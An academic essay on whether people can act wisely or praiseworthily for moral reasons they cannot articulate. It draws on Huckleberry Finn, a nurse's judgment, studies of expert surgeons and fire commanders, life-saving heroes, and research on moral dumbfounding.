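Bennett thinks principles should sometimes override feelings. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over, however sorry she feels. Principles also help people behave decently when they are too angry or depressed to feel much sympathy. But he thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist.

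If Bennett is right, Huck is not an example of someone acting for a reason he can't state, because he had no reason. He just couldn't bring himself to turn Jim in, as some people can't bring themselves to kill a chicken.

### Did Huck act for a reason?

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly thinks Huck may have had a very good reason. She defines the moral worth of an action as how much praise or blame the person deserves for it. A grocer who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business does the right thing but deserves no moral praise, since his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. She concludes that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

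Wanting to do the right thing is not enough to make someone praiseworthy for doing it. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron could explain his principle, but he still deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

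On Arpaly's reading, Huck is Ron's opposite. On the raft he finds that Jim shares his language, superstitions and much of his knowledge, and to his own surprise he apologises to Jim. He comes to perceive Jim as a person without ever thinking it through, and this is largely why he can't betray him. Jim's personhood is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reason. He doesn't know that it is a good reason, or even that he is acting on it. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge" and compares him with a student who preaches selfishness from *Atlas Shrugged* but loses sleep helping his classmates.

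Some philosophers would deny that Huck could act for a reason so well hidden from him. Boswell discusses a man who kneels without knowing why, though he unconsciously hopes for forgiveness. Boswell grants that this hope may have moved the man, but denies that it was his reason for kneeling, in a sense of "reason" drawn from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Huck is less ignorant than this man, however. He knows that he is protecting Jim and that Jim trusts him, but he doesn't believe that any of this justifies lying.

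Cullity's account of responding to a reason would cover Huck. To respond to a reason, a person must be sensitive to the fact that provides it, the situation must strike him as calling for a certain response because of that fact, and this impression must guide his behaviour, so that he would adjust it to make sure he responded in that way. A situation can strike someone as calling for a response even if he believes it doesn't, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. So it can seem to Huck that he has to help Jim, even though he believes he shouldn't.

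Huck also adjusts what he does to keep the slave hunters from searching the raft. After telling them that the man on board is white, he makes up an elaborate story that the man is his father and has smallpox. A boy who had merely lost his nerve could have stopped talking and let them look. The story suggests that Huck was trying to protect Jim, which is more than Bennett's talk of weakness implies. But it doesn't show whether he did so because he saw Jim as a person or because he couldn't bear to see a friend suffer.

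### What the rest of the novel suggests

Bennett and Arpaly concentrate on one chapter. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks that the end of the book counts against both of them. By then Jim is a prisoner in a cabin on a plantation, and Huck could easily free him. Instead, Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants an escape like the ones in adventure novels. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is delighted with how well this works.

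A good-natured boy would be unlikely to do this to a friend he saw as fully a person. Later Jim gives up a good chance of escape to stay with Tom, who has been shot, and Huck decides that Jim is "white inside". Huck has made an exception for Jim without changing his mind about anyone else in slavery.

Clarke therefore suggests that Huck had sensed much less on the river than Arpaly thinks. Perhaps he felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got, and shouldn't be sold to a plantation far from his family. This would explain his lie to the slave hunters equally well, but Clarke thinks that by Arpaly's standard Huck would then deserve no praise. So her verdict depends on which unconscious thought moved him, and we can't determine that from the evidence. Clarke accepts that people can deserve praise for doing what they believe is wrong, but he thinks we should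 be slower to say that someone has.

Clarke may be too strict about what Huck would deserve. Handing Jim over is surely wrong partly because Jim would lose his family, so if Huck had been moved by that, he would have had one of the right reasons, though not the most important one. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect the moral worth of an action. If so, Huck could deserve some praise without seeing that Jim was his equal.

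Arpaly says that Huck has no idea he is doing the right thing, but Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks he is torn. When Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In his reading copy, he added a line in which Huck, paddling away from Jim, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If Huck felt that way when he lied, he no longer had a judgment about what was right, so he didn't act against one.

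Holton calls acting for a moral reason without being aware of it "moral blindsight", after a condition in which people respond to things they seem unaware of seeing. He thinks it is possible but rare, because people like to think well of themselves and so will usually notice when they have a good motive. Arpaly also mentions Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who saved many of his Jewish workers from the Nazis. Spielberg's film can leave the impression that Schindler thought he was only being weak, but Holton argues from Thomas Keneally's book that the real Schindler knew quite well what he was doing and why.

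Arpaly has replied that it doesn't matter whether she has understood Twain correctly. This is fair if the aim is to show that someone could deserve praise for an action he believes is wrong. But a fictional example can't show whether real people are like that. Interviewing people who have done admirable things is a better way to find out.

Holton quotes a memory from Twain's childhood that is closer to the nurse's situation. When Twain was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly. The ore hit the slave on the head and killed him. Twain believed that an owner had the right to kill his slave, but the killing still seemed "somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why. He suspected the truth, whereas Huck, as Arpaly describes him, doesn't suspect that he is doing right. The nurse is more confident than Twain was, but she has the same difficulty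 explaining her judgment.

### A good act, a good character and good judgment

Philosophers disagree about whether Huck's lie has moral worth. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he should help Jim. Taylor (2012) disagrees in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* and argues that Huck does deserve praise. Sliwa (2016) holds that an action has moral worth only if the person cares about doing right and knows that the action is right. By that standard, Huck's lie as Arpaly describes it would not have moral worth.

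Even if Arpaly is right that the lie has moral worth, Huck might not be virtuous, because a virtue is a lasting disposition and he might have behaved worse the next day. Julia Driver notes in her review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* that she counts Huck as virtuous, while Arpaly argues only that he deserves praise. Driver judges character traits by their consequences, so on her view Huck can be virtuous even though he misunderstands what he is doing. But the consequences of his sympathy were mixed. It saved Jim from the slave hunters but didn't protect him from Tom Sawyer. And when Jim talked about getting his children back, Huck felt sorry for their owner, a man he had never met.

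Huck is even less likely to be wise. A wise person judges well, and when Huck asked himself what to do, he concluded that he should turn Jim in. On Arpaly's reading, he still believed this when he lied, so he acted well by going against his own judgment rather than by following it, as a wise person does. On Holton's reading, Huck had begun to doubt his conclusion, but someone too confused to reach any judgment isn't wise either.

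Huck also learns nothing from the episode. Since he would have felt bad whatever he did, he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Clarke blames this decision for much of what follows. Abolitionists were working in towns a short boat trip from Huck's home, but he never wonders whether they might have a point. Clarke concludes that people who give up conscious moral deliberation have almost no chance of discovering that their assumptions are wrong.

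That seems true, but Huck had deliberated before he set off in the canoe, and this almost led him to betray Jim. He thought hard about what he owed Miss Watson but never considered whether she could rightfully own a man. More deliberation would have helped only if he had considered that question.

Huck's case therefore shows at most that someone can do a praiseworthy thing without being able to give the reason that makes it right, not that someone can be wise without being able to explain herself. Huck is able to give reasons, since he can say exactly why he thinks he should turn Jim in, but all the reasons he gives are bad.

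### Alison Hills on moral understanding

The nurse differs from Huck because she correctly believes that waiting is right. But someone can have such a belief without much wisdom. Suppose she tells her junior colleague to wait for the daughter, and he does so because he trusts her. He knows that waiting is right but not why, so he will have to ask her again in the next case. He lacks what Hills calls moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong.

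Hills thinks that moral understanding consists of several abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation of why an act is right, give one herself, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, both in this case and in similar ones. In a 2009 paper quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' talk announcement *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills says that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass". The colleague only has access to someone else's moral compass.

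In *The Intellectuals and the Virtues* (2015), Hills defends a version of Intellectualism on which a virtuous person must always be able to have an explicit, conscious grasp of the reasons why her action is right. She agrees with Annas about this but doesn't think Annas's argument establishes it, so she adds her own defence. She argues, in part, that justice and compassion often call for justifying oneself and giving advice.

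Like Annas, Hills doesn't require a virtuous person to think about her reasons while she acts. Hills may not even require the ability to speak, since a nurse who could no longer speak after a stroke could still go through her reasons in her head.

But "always" makes the conclusion very demanding in another way. Suppose the nurse can explain almost everything she does on the ward, but not why she stood in one patient's doorway for a moment before going in. It was the right thing to do and put him at ease, and no one will ever ask her about it. It would be odd to say that she is less kind than a nurse who did the same thing and could explain it. People often need to justify themselves or give advice, but this is better support for the claim that a virtuous person can usually grasp her reasons explicitly than for the claim that she always can.

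Hills could reply that no one knows in advance which of her actions she will have to justify, so a virtuous person has to be ready to justify any of them. This is a good reason to want the general ability, but not to think less of someone who occasionally lacks it, just as we don't think an interpreter is incompetent because she is sometimes stuck for a word. Hills may be describing complete virtue, which perhaps nobody has. If so, she could agree that the nurse is wiser than most people and claim only that the nurse would be better still if she could explain the pause in the doorway.

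### Can people understand more than they can explain?

The abilities in Hills's account don't always go together. The nurse might be excellent at drawing the right conclusion about new patients but hopeless at explaining it. Sliwa (2017) argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong.

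Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, describes how people often come to value something by experiencing it, when hearing the arguments for it would not have been enough, and then can't fully communicate their reasons to someone who hasn't had the experience. For example, a woman who has sat with her father while he died may understand far better than before why people shouldn't have to die alone. If asked why, she might give only the explanation she would have given a year earlier, that it is frightening and that company helps. But she can still explain something, so the example doesn't show that someone could understand without being able to explain anything.

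On Sliwa's view, the nurse could qualify without explaining anything, as long as she knows when it is right to wait. But her colleague can also find out what is right by asking her, so Sliwa has to say why this doesn't give him understanding. The natural answer is that the nurse responds to the reasons themselves and he doesn't. According to Croce, both sides in this dispute take moral understanding to involve some engagement with the reasons why something is so.

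In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that moral understanding is sometimes about how a fact bears on what to do, rather than why an act is right or wrong. For example, you might be lying in bed on a Sunday morning, wondering whether to go for a run, when you hear a removal van and remember that you promised to help a friend move. You forget about running and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture. You have understood how your promise bears on what to do, even if you have no idea why promises are binding, which philosophers still debate. Dishaw suggests that this kind of understanding requires at least that the fact is true, that you are aware of it and think it matters, and that you would use it well if you deliberated.

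Someone can also explain perfectly why an act is wrong and still have a poor understanding of why. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. The manager can say why this would be wrong: the patients who could no longer afford it could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. But he doesn't see why that should stop him. Dishaw argues that the manager fails to understand, and doesn't merely fail to care, because a manager who merely gave in to greed would still conclude that he shouldn't raise the price, and this one never does. His explanation is as good as a moral philosopher's, so being able to explain why an act is wrong can't be enough for wisdom.

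Dishaw's account only partly supports the nurse. The person in bed can't say why promises matter, but he can say "I promised", and Dishaw requires him to be aware of that fact. So Dishaw's examples show that someone can understand without having a general principle, but they don't show that someone can understand without having noticed anything. The nurse meets his conditions if she saw that the man was frightened and alone, even if she can't find the words, but not if she waited without being aware of anything about him.

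Iris Murdoch went further. In *The Idea of Perfection* she listed among the facts that philosophers had forgotten "that an unexamined life can be virtuous". She didn't argue for this, but thought a good theory would have to make room for it. Her most famous example may show what she meant. A woman thinks her son has married a vulgar, noisy girl. Suspecting that she is being snobbish and jealous, she looks again and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and cheerful. She is polite to the girl throughout, so only her view of her changes. It changes because she pays careful attention to another person, which Murdoch's virtuous peasant could do without any theory, and as well as a philosopher.

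But the mother-in-law does examine herself. If she had never wondered whether she was jealous, she would have gone on thinking her daughter-in-law was vulgar. A person can do without such self-examination as long as he already sees other people fairly. Huck didn't see them fairly, and because he never examined himself, he kept the beliefs about slavery that he grew up with.

### How the nurse could show that she understands

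If the nurse can say only "it wasn't the moment", the ward manager will have to look at how she treats other patients. Cullity notes that a young child who has been told that one act is wrong, such as spitefully damaging someone else's things, may recognise other acts of the same kind before he can name what is wrong with them. A child who can do this has clearly understood something.

The manager could look for cases that differ from the original in one important way. Suppose the same man must sign a surgical consent form before his daughter can arrive. Another man is just as frightened, but his daughter makes his fear worse. A third is calm and asks for his result while his daughter is parking the car. A woman has no family but has made friends with the patient in the next bed. If the nurse tells the three men their results without waiting for their daughters, and asks the woman whether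 she would like her friend to join them, she has more than a habit of waiting for relatives. She seems to be responding to what each patient can take in and the harm a delay would do, though she has never stated a principle about either.

The manager would have to be careful when two possible reasons tend to occur together. If most of the frightened patients get their results late in the day, the nurse might be putting off difficult conversations because she is tired. The manager could check whether she also waits with frightened patients in the mornings, and whether she delays bad news for calm patients at the end of a shift.

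The nurse could also show that she understands by how she responds to other people's explanations, since Hills counts following an explanation among the abilities that make up moral understanding. Suppose the colleague suggests that she waited because the man was alone. She shakes her head and points to the man in the end bed, who was also alone but whom she told straight away. The colleague then suggests that the first man had stopped listening, and she agrees. She couldn't produce the right explanation, but she could recognise it and use a contrasting case to reject a wrong one. The colleague should also offer her several plausible wrong explanations, because people may accept any explanation that makes them look good.

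The nurse can now explain more than she could at the start of this conversation. Many people who seem unable to explain themselves may also need only to be asked the right questions. If she still could not explain her judgments after being asked, but kept judging new cases correctly, it would be hard to deny that she understood them. She would be a worse teacher and would have trouble answering the man's son, but her patients would still hear bad news at the right time.

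The manager would also need to include cases that test more than timing. Suppose a patient is terrified but has said clearly that he wants to hear any result before his family does. If the nurse still waits for his family before telling him, she hasn't understood that the decision is his, even if she is good at recognising fear.

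## How much can experts and moral exemplars tell us about their own decisions?

The nurse could say more about her judgment once her colleague asked the right questions, and the same seems to be true of surgeons. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three bowel surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could, and afterwards let them add anything they had left out. An interviewer who had studied the films then questioned each surgeon in detail about their decisions, a method called cognitive task analysis. The researchers used these interviews to compile a list of 26 essential steps and another of important decisions, and counted how many each surgeon had described while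 teaching.

The surgeons mentioned between 46% and 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions, such as how hard to push without harming the patient. The exact percentages don't mean much, because Sullivan and colleagues count 14 decisions in one place and 16 in another. Some of the omissions were probably harmless, since the steps include obtaining consent and lubricating the instrument, which a surgeon might think too obvious to mention to another doctor.

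Sullivan and colleagues think experts omit decisions because they have "literally lost access" to them. But the lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so for each omitted decision, at least one of the three could describe it when asked.

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and researchers interviewed three others to establish its steps. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The interviewed surgeons described 20 of 46 steps without help and 31 with prompting. They may have been unable to put the other 15 into words, or some of these may have been steps that only their colleagues take. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh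 and colleagues, 2012) found that trauma surgeons left out nearly 70% of the decisions when they described an artery repair unaided, although the fuller description used for comparison came from an interview with just one surgeon.

Nobody doubts that these surgeons are experts, so being an expert can't require giving a complete account of what one does. But every surgeon described a good deal without help and more with it. These results are compatible with a modest constitutive requirement, on which an expert need only be able to say what mattered and why. The researchers were also mainly interested in what the surgeons did and how. A surgeon could have listed all 26 steps without knowing why any of them worked, and Socrates would still have said that such a surgeon had only a knack.

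### Does explaining a skill help?

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested whether fuller explanations help learners. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to learn the same airway operation from either the usual lesson or one that drew on detailed interviews with six experts. When the participants performed the operation on a model, those who had the new lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14. The two groups' scores on a written test did not differ significantly.

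This is only weak evidence for a developmental requirement. The groups had different instructors, and the examiners marked the trainees with the checklist from which the researchers had built the new lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching to the test. Feldon and Stowe add, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, that earlier studies of such teaching did not separate the benefit of better content from the benefit of better lesson design. Even if the trainees benefited from the explanations, the experts had help producing them. A profession could teach its beginners in words even if its best practitioners explained themselves badly, as long as someone questioned them.

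There is also some evidence that experts can think too much. Stichter cites research in which skilled people who abandoned their first plan for a later one usually ended up with a worse plan. This is a reason not to make the nurse defend her decision before she acts, since she might switch to whatever is easiest to defend. The concern doesn't apply to asking her for an explanation the next day, when it can no longer affect what she decides.

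### How fire commanders decide

Klein (2008), a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, describes interviews with fire crew commanders about recent difficult fires. Klein and his colleagues had expected the commanders to choose between two plans, but most considered only one. A commander recognised what kind of fire it was and thought of a plan that usually works on such fires. He then imagined carrying it out in that building. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and if he couldn't fix it, he went on to the next plan that occurred to him. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making and estimates that the commanders made 80% to 90% of their decisions this way.

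The figure comes from what the commanders said in interviews, even though people often cite these findings to show that experts can't explain their decisions. The model also has a conscious part. A commander can report what he imagined when he considered a plan, for example that the floor would give way before his crew reached the stairs, but he may not be able to say why that plan came to mind first.

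He will also struggle if someone asks why he sent his crew in at the back and not through the roof, because he never compared the two. He could compare them now and give an excellent answer, but it would be a reconstruction. The nurse is better placed when her colleague asks why she waited with the man but not with the woman. She treated the two patients differently, so she has an actual difference in behaviour to explain, even if she didn't think about it at the time.

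According to Stichter, people describe their thinking more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain it later. But while thinking aloud, they voice only the thoughts that happen to occur to them, which are seldom detailed and don't amount to an explanation.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

Klein admires expert intuition, but Daniel Kahneman, whom Stichter cites on practice and feedback, spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they mostly agreed. They set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular, so that what a person can notice reliably predicts what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice with prompt, clear feedback.

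Neither condition requires experts to explain their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care for newborn babies who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in medical books, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. These signs became the basis for a training course. The nurses' judgments had deserved trust before anyone asked about them, because sick babies do show early signs and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right.

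Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on how confident someone feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their evidence is, even if the evidence is poor. A neat explanation could therefore make a bad judgment more convincing, both to the person who made it and to a manager deciding whether to trust her. But Kahneman and Klein also think that unskilled people are even less likely than skilled ones to know where their judgments come from. If so, someone who can accurately say what she noticed shows slight evidence of skill, but a manager would first need to know that her account is accurate.

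Parts of ethical life meet both conditions. Most people can hear that a friend is tired or upset, and someone who makes a tactless remark often finds out within seconds. Musschenga (2009), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, accepts that we understand other people largely by intuition, but denies that this shows that our intuitions about matters of life and death are reliable. If doctors agree that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most, a researcher can check whether their quick judgments picked out that patient. No one can check intuitions about genetically modifying animals to produce medicines in this way, because people don't agree on what would make an answer correct.

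Agreement would not solve the whole problem, because the results of many ethical decisions come late or never. A mother who leaves her children with their grandparents to work abroad may learn years later that they were lonely, but she will never learn how they would have fared if she had stayed and been poor.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them himself. A father who senses that his daughter is keeping secrets may do something similar. He reads her messages, she begins to hide things from him, and he concludes that he was right. More years of this would make him more confident without improving his judgment.

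Many people are also expert at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of research on different professions that lists nurses both among those with real expertise and among those who perform poorly despite their experience. It lists psychiatrists and court judges only among the poor performers. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim of Benner's psychiatric nurse that she was never wrong.

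Arridge (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* that experts in many fields have reliable intuitions about their subject, and that there is no good reason to think morality is an exception. Philosophers should therefore test their theories against the judgments of unusually good people. An exemplar could help with this without explaining anything, as long as she could say what she would do. Arridge may well be right about people who already have moral expertise. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions raise the question of how anyone acquires it, and in some parts of life perhaps nobody gets the feedback they would need.

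A moral expert who can't explain her reasons therefore deserves trust where she has learned from clear results. Where there are no such results, we have little reason to rely on her intuition, or on that of someone with the same experience who can explain his reasons. But other people can criticise the reasons he gives, which is useful if the critics don't all share his prejudices.

### People who risk their lives for strangers

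The surgeons already knew what they were trying to achieve. The list of colonoscopy decisions doesn't include whether a frail man of ninety would be better off without the examination. Studies like these can count against the view that being able to explain one's reasons is part of having a skill. But practical wisdom includes judging which ends are worth pursuing, and being able to explain one's reasons might still be part of judging that well. People who have made admirable moral choices are more relevant to that question.

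In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) studied winners of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save others. They collected 51 statements from news interviews in which medal winners described their decision to help. About 300 people recruited online then rated statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The medal winners' statements averaged 2.61, compared with 2.84 for ordinary people's stories about following their intuition and 6.23 for their stories about careful reasoning. Of the medal winners' statements, 92% fell on the intuitive side of the scale. A student who had rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

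Some of the rescuers did not have to act quickly. A separate group of raters estimated that in 36 of the 51 cases, the rescuer had at least a minute before it would have been too late. But a minute may seem shorter to a rescuer beside a burning car than to a rater reading about it.

Rand and Epstein admit that newspapers may have chosen unrepresentative rescuers, that people may misremember frightening events, and that the statements may not match what the rescuers were thinking at the time. Modesty could also lead a rescuer to say that he just acted. And because everyone in the sample tried to help, we can't tell from their statements whether acting without thinking makes people more likely to help, since someone who stood on the bank and did nothing may not have thought about it either.

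Even if the statements are accurate, they show only that the rescuers decided quickly, and people can often explain quick decisions. Kermit Kubitz was in a bakery when a man stabbed a fifteen-year-old girl. He fought the man and was stabbed himself. He thought it was "just instinct", but then gave a good reason: "if it were my daughter, you'd do it for me." Rand and Epstein studied how the rescuers decided, not whether they could justify their decisions, so their ratings don't count against Annas or Hills.

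An instinct may also be the result of earlier thought. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes two men, Frost and Gallant, who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. Frost grew up in South Africa, where the violence of apartheid and bullying at school led him to train himself to "override" his fear when someone else needed help. A parole board later asked Gallant whether his part in stopping the attacker was similar to an assault he had once committed. He said that an unhealthy belief about violence had been behind the assault, while his actions at London Bridge were "more instinctive and selfless". Gallant had an obvious motive to draw this contrast, since he was seeking release from prison, but he could still explain how an act he called instinctive differed from another one.

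### Moral leaders and Kohlberg's interview

People who give decades to a cause must repeatedly judge what matters in life, whereas pulling a stranger out of a burning car takes great courage but usually little such judgment. In *Some Do Care* (1994), Colby and Damon studied 23 American moral leaders who had worked for causes such as civil rights and helping the poor, often at great personal risk. They later argued in *Why a true account of human development requires exemplar research* (2013) that psychologists who study only the general population get a bleak picture of people as irrational and self-interested.

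The leaders' scores on Kohlberg's measure of moral reasoning ranged from his middle level to his highest, the level of universal principles. If they were wise, wisdom doesn't require the kind of justification that Kohlberg ranked highest. But people who score at the middle level still give reasons. A woman might say she runs a soup kitchen because her church taught her to feed the hungry and her neighbours are hungry. Kohlberg would not have given this a high score, but it explains what she does and why she does it there.

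The sample probably also favours articulate people, since leaders usually have to persuade others to join them. Researchers would be much less likely to find a man who had quietly looked after his neighbours for forty years and couldn't explain why. We therefore can't learn from the study how many such people there are or how wise they are.

### Recognising a reason without being able to produce it

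The psychologist James Rest thought that Kohlberg's interview underestimated people because they got credit only for ideas they could put into words themselves. In his Defining Issues Test, people instead rate how important ready-made considerations are to a decision. For example, they might rate how much it matters that the community upholds its laws. The version in *Moral judgement among university students in Ica* has six stories, including one based on Heinz and the drug, with twelve questions or statements for each. Rest also included some impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds profound.

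People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Kahneman and Klein's example is a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" works. They also say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov noticed patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed but could see once someone led them through them. Someone who does badly in Kohlberg's interview might similarly understand moral considerations tacitly but be unable to bring them to mind when an interviewer asks for them.

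But a person who agrees that "sky" is the answer may not have known it before. Similarly, a student who reads that Heinz's wife has a right to life may be realizing for the first time that this matters. His rating shows that he can appreciate the reason, but not that it has ever guided him. To find out whether it has, a researcher would have to compare the reasons he picks with what he does when they apply.

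Rest's test also lists things people might consider, whereas a wise person has to notice them herself. The nurse's junior colleague could read a description of the ward and correctly mark "the patient is alone and frightened" as very important, then walk past a frightened man the next afternoon without noticing anything wrong.

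## Are the moral reasons people give afterwards the ones that moved them?

People who recognise a good reason may sincerely but wrongly believe that they acted on it. Psychologists can detect this mistake by controlling what influences a choice and then asking people to explain it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

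In an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people couldn't find it until Maier casually set a cord swinging as he wandered around the room, and then they typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had given some people a useless hint before swinging the cord, and all of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

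People make similar mistakes about ethical choices. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. When asked "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the bystanders had influenced them, people kept denying it. If the nurse found it easier to leave the man's room because two other nurses were on duty and one of them might tell him, she would probably never mention it.

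Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a choice usually judge what would plausibly cause a choice like that, rather than looking back at how they made it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked why people enjoy parties, and then checked that her worst enemies hadn't come. As support, Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who only read about several of the experiments predicted the same wrong explanations that the participants gave. If outsiders can produce the same explanations, we have little reason to think the participants had any special knowledge of what moved them.

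These findings have limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The position of the stockings may have made the difference without being the most important cause, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A patient's fear is both, so the nurse may well be right if she says that it made her wait. But she would probably say the same if she had waited for some other reason, so her colleague can't tell from her explanation alone whether fear was the reason.

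### Haidt and the brother and sister

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, raised a similar doubt about moral reasoning in general. He argued that people usually judge by intuition, a sudden feeling of approval or disapproval, and look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. As Musschenga explains, Haidt accepts that people sometimes override their first intuition by reasoning, but thinks this is rare. Kurth had this kind of view in mind when he discussed whether deliberation merely rationalises decisions.

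Haidt's most famous evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. The students discussed stories about Heinz and the stolen drug, cannibalism, and two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. Julie and Mark use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers also invited the students to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls.

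At first, only 20% of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons. If a student mentioned inbreeding, he pointed out that the couple had used contraception, and if she mentioned emotional damage, he reminded her that the story had none. By the end, 32% thought the act was acceptable. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding: people keep a moral judgment, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, although they can't support it with reasons.

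The reasons students gave first are more of a problem for anyone who trusts explanations than their later admissions that they had run out, since a student who admits this is not inventing a reason. A student who condemned the act only because of inbreeding should have changed her mind when she remembered the contraception. Most students gave up such reasons but kept their judgment, so Haidt concluded that the judgment had never depended on those reasons.

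The study became very influential for its size. It was a 29-page departmental report at Lund University and was never published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says that it was the only evidence of moral dumbfounding for almost two decades.

### Did the students really have no reasons?

The students may not have accepted the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the couple did. None of them changed their minds after hearing the counterarguments, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. They had stopped mentioning harm because the interviewer had told them there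 was none. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of these students said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

An act can also be wrong because it was risky, even if it turned out well. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. In their first experiment, which changed the siblings to cousins, people who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong. This could mean only that people look for risks in acts they already condemn. But in a later experiment, people judged the act more harshly when their attention was drawn to harm that could have happened, so at least some of them were responding to a reason.

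Royzman and colleagues then looked for students who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the couple had caused no harm and that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of the 14 had condemned the act anyway. After the researchers interviewed them, only one still condemned it without resolving the contradiction.

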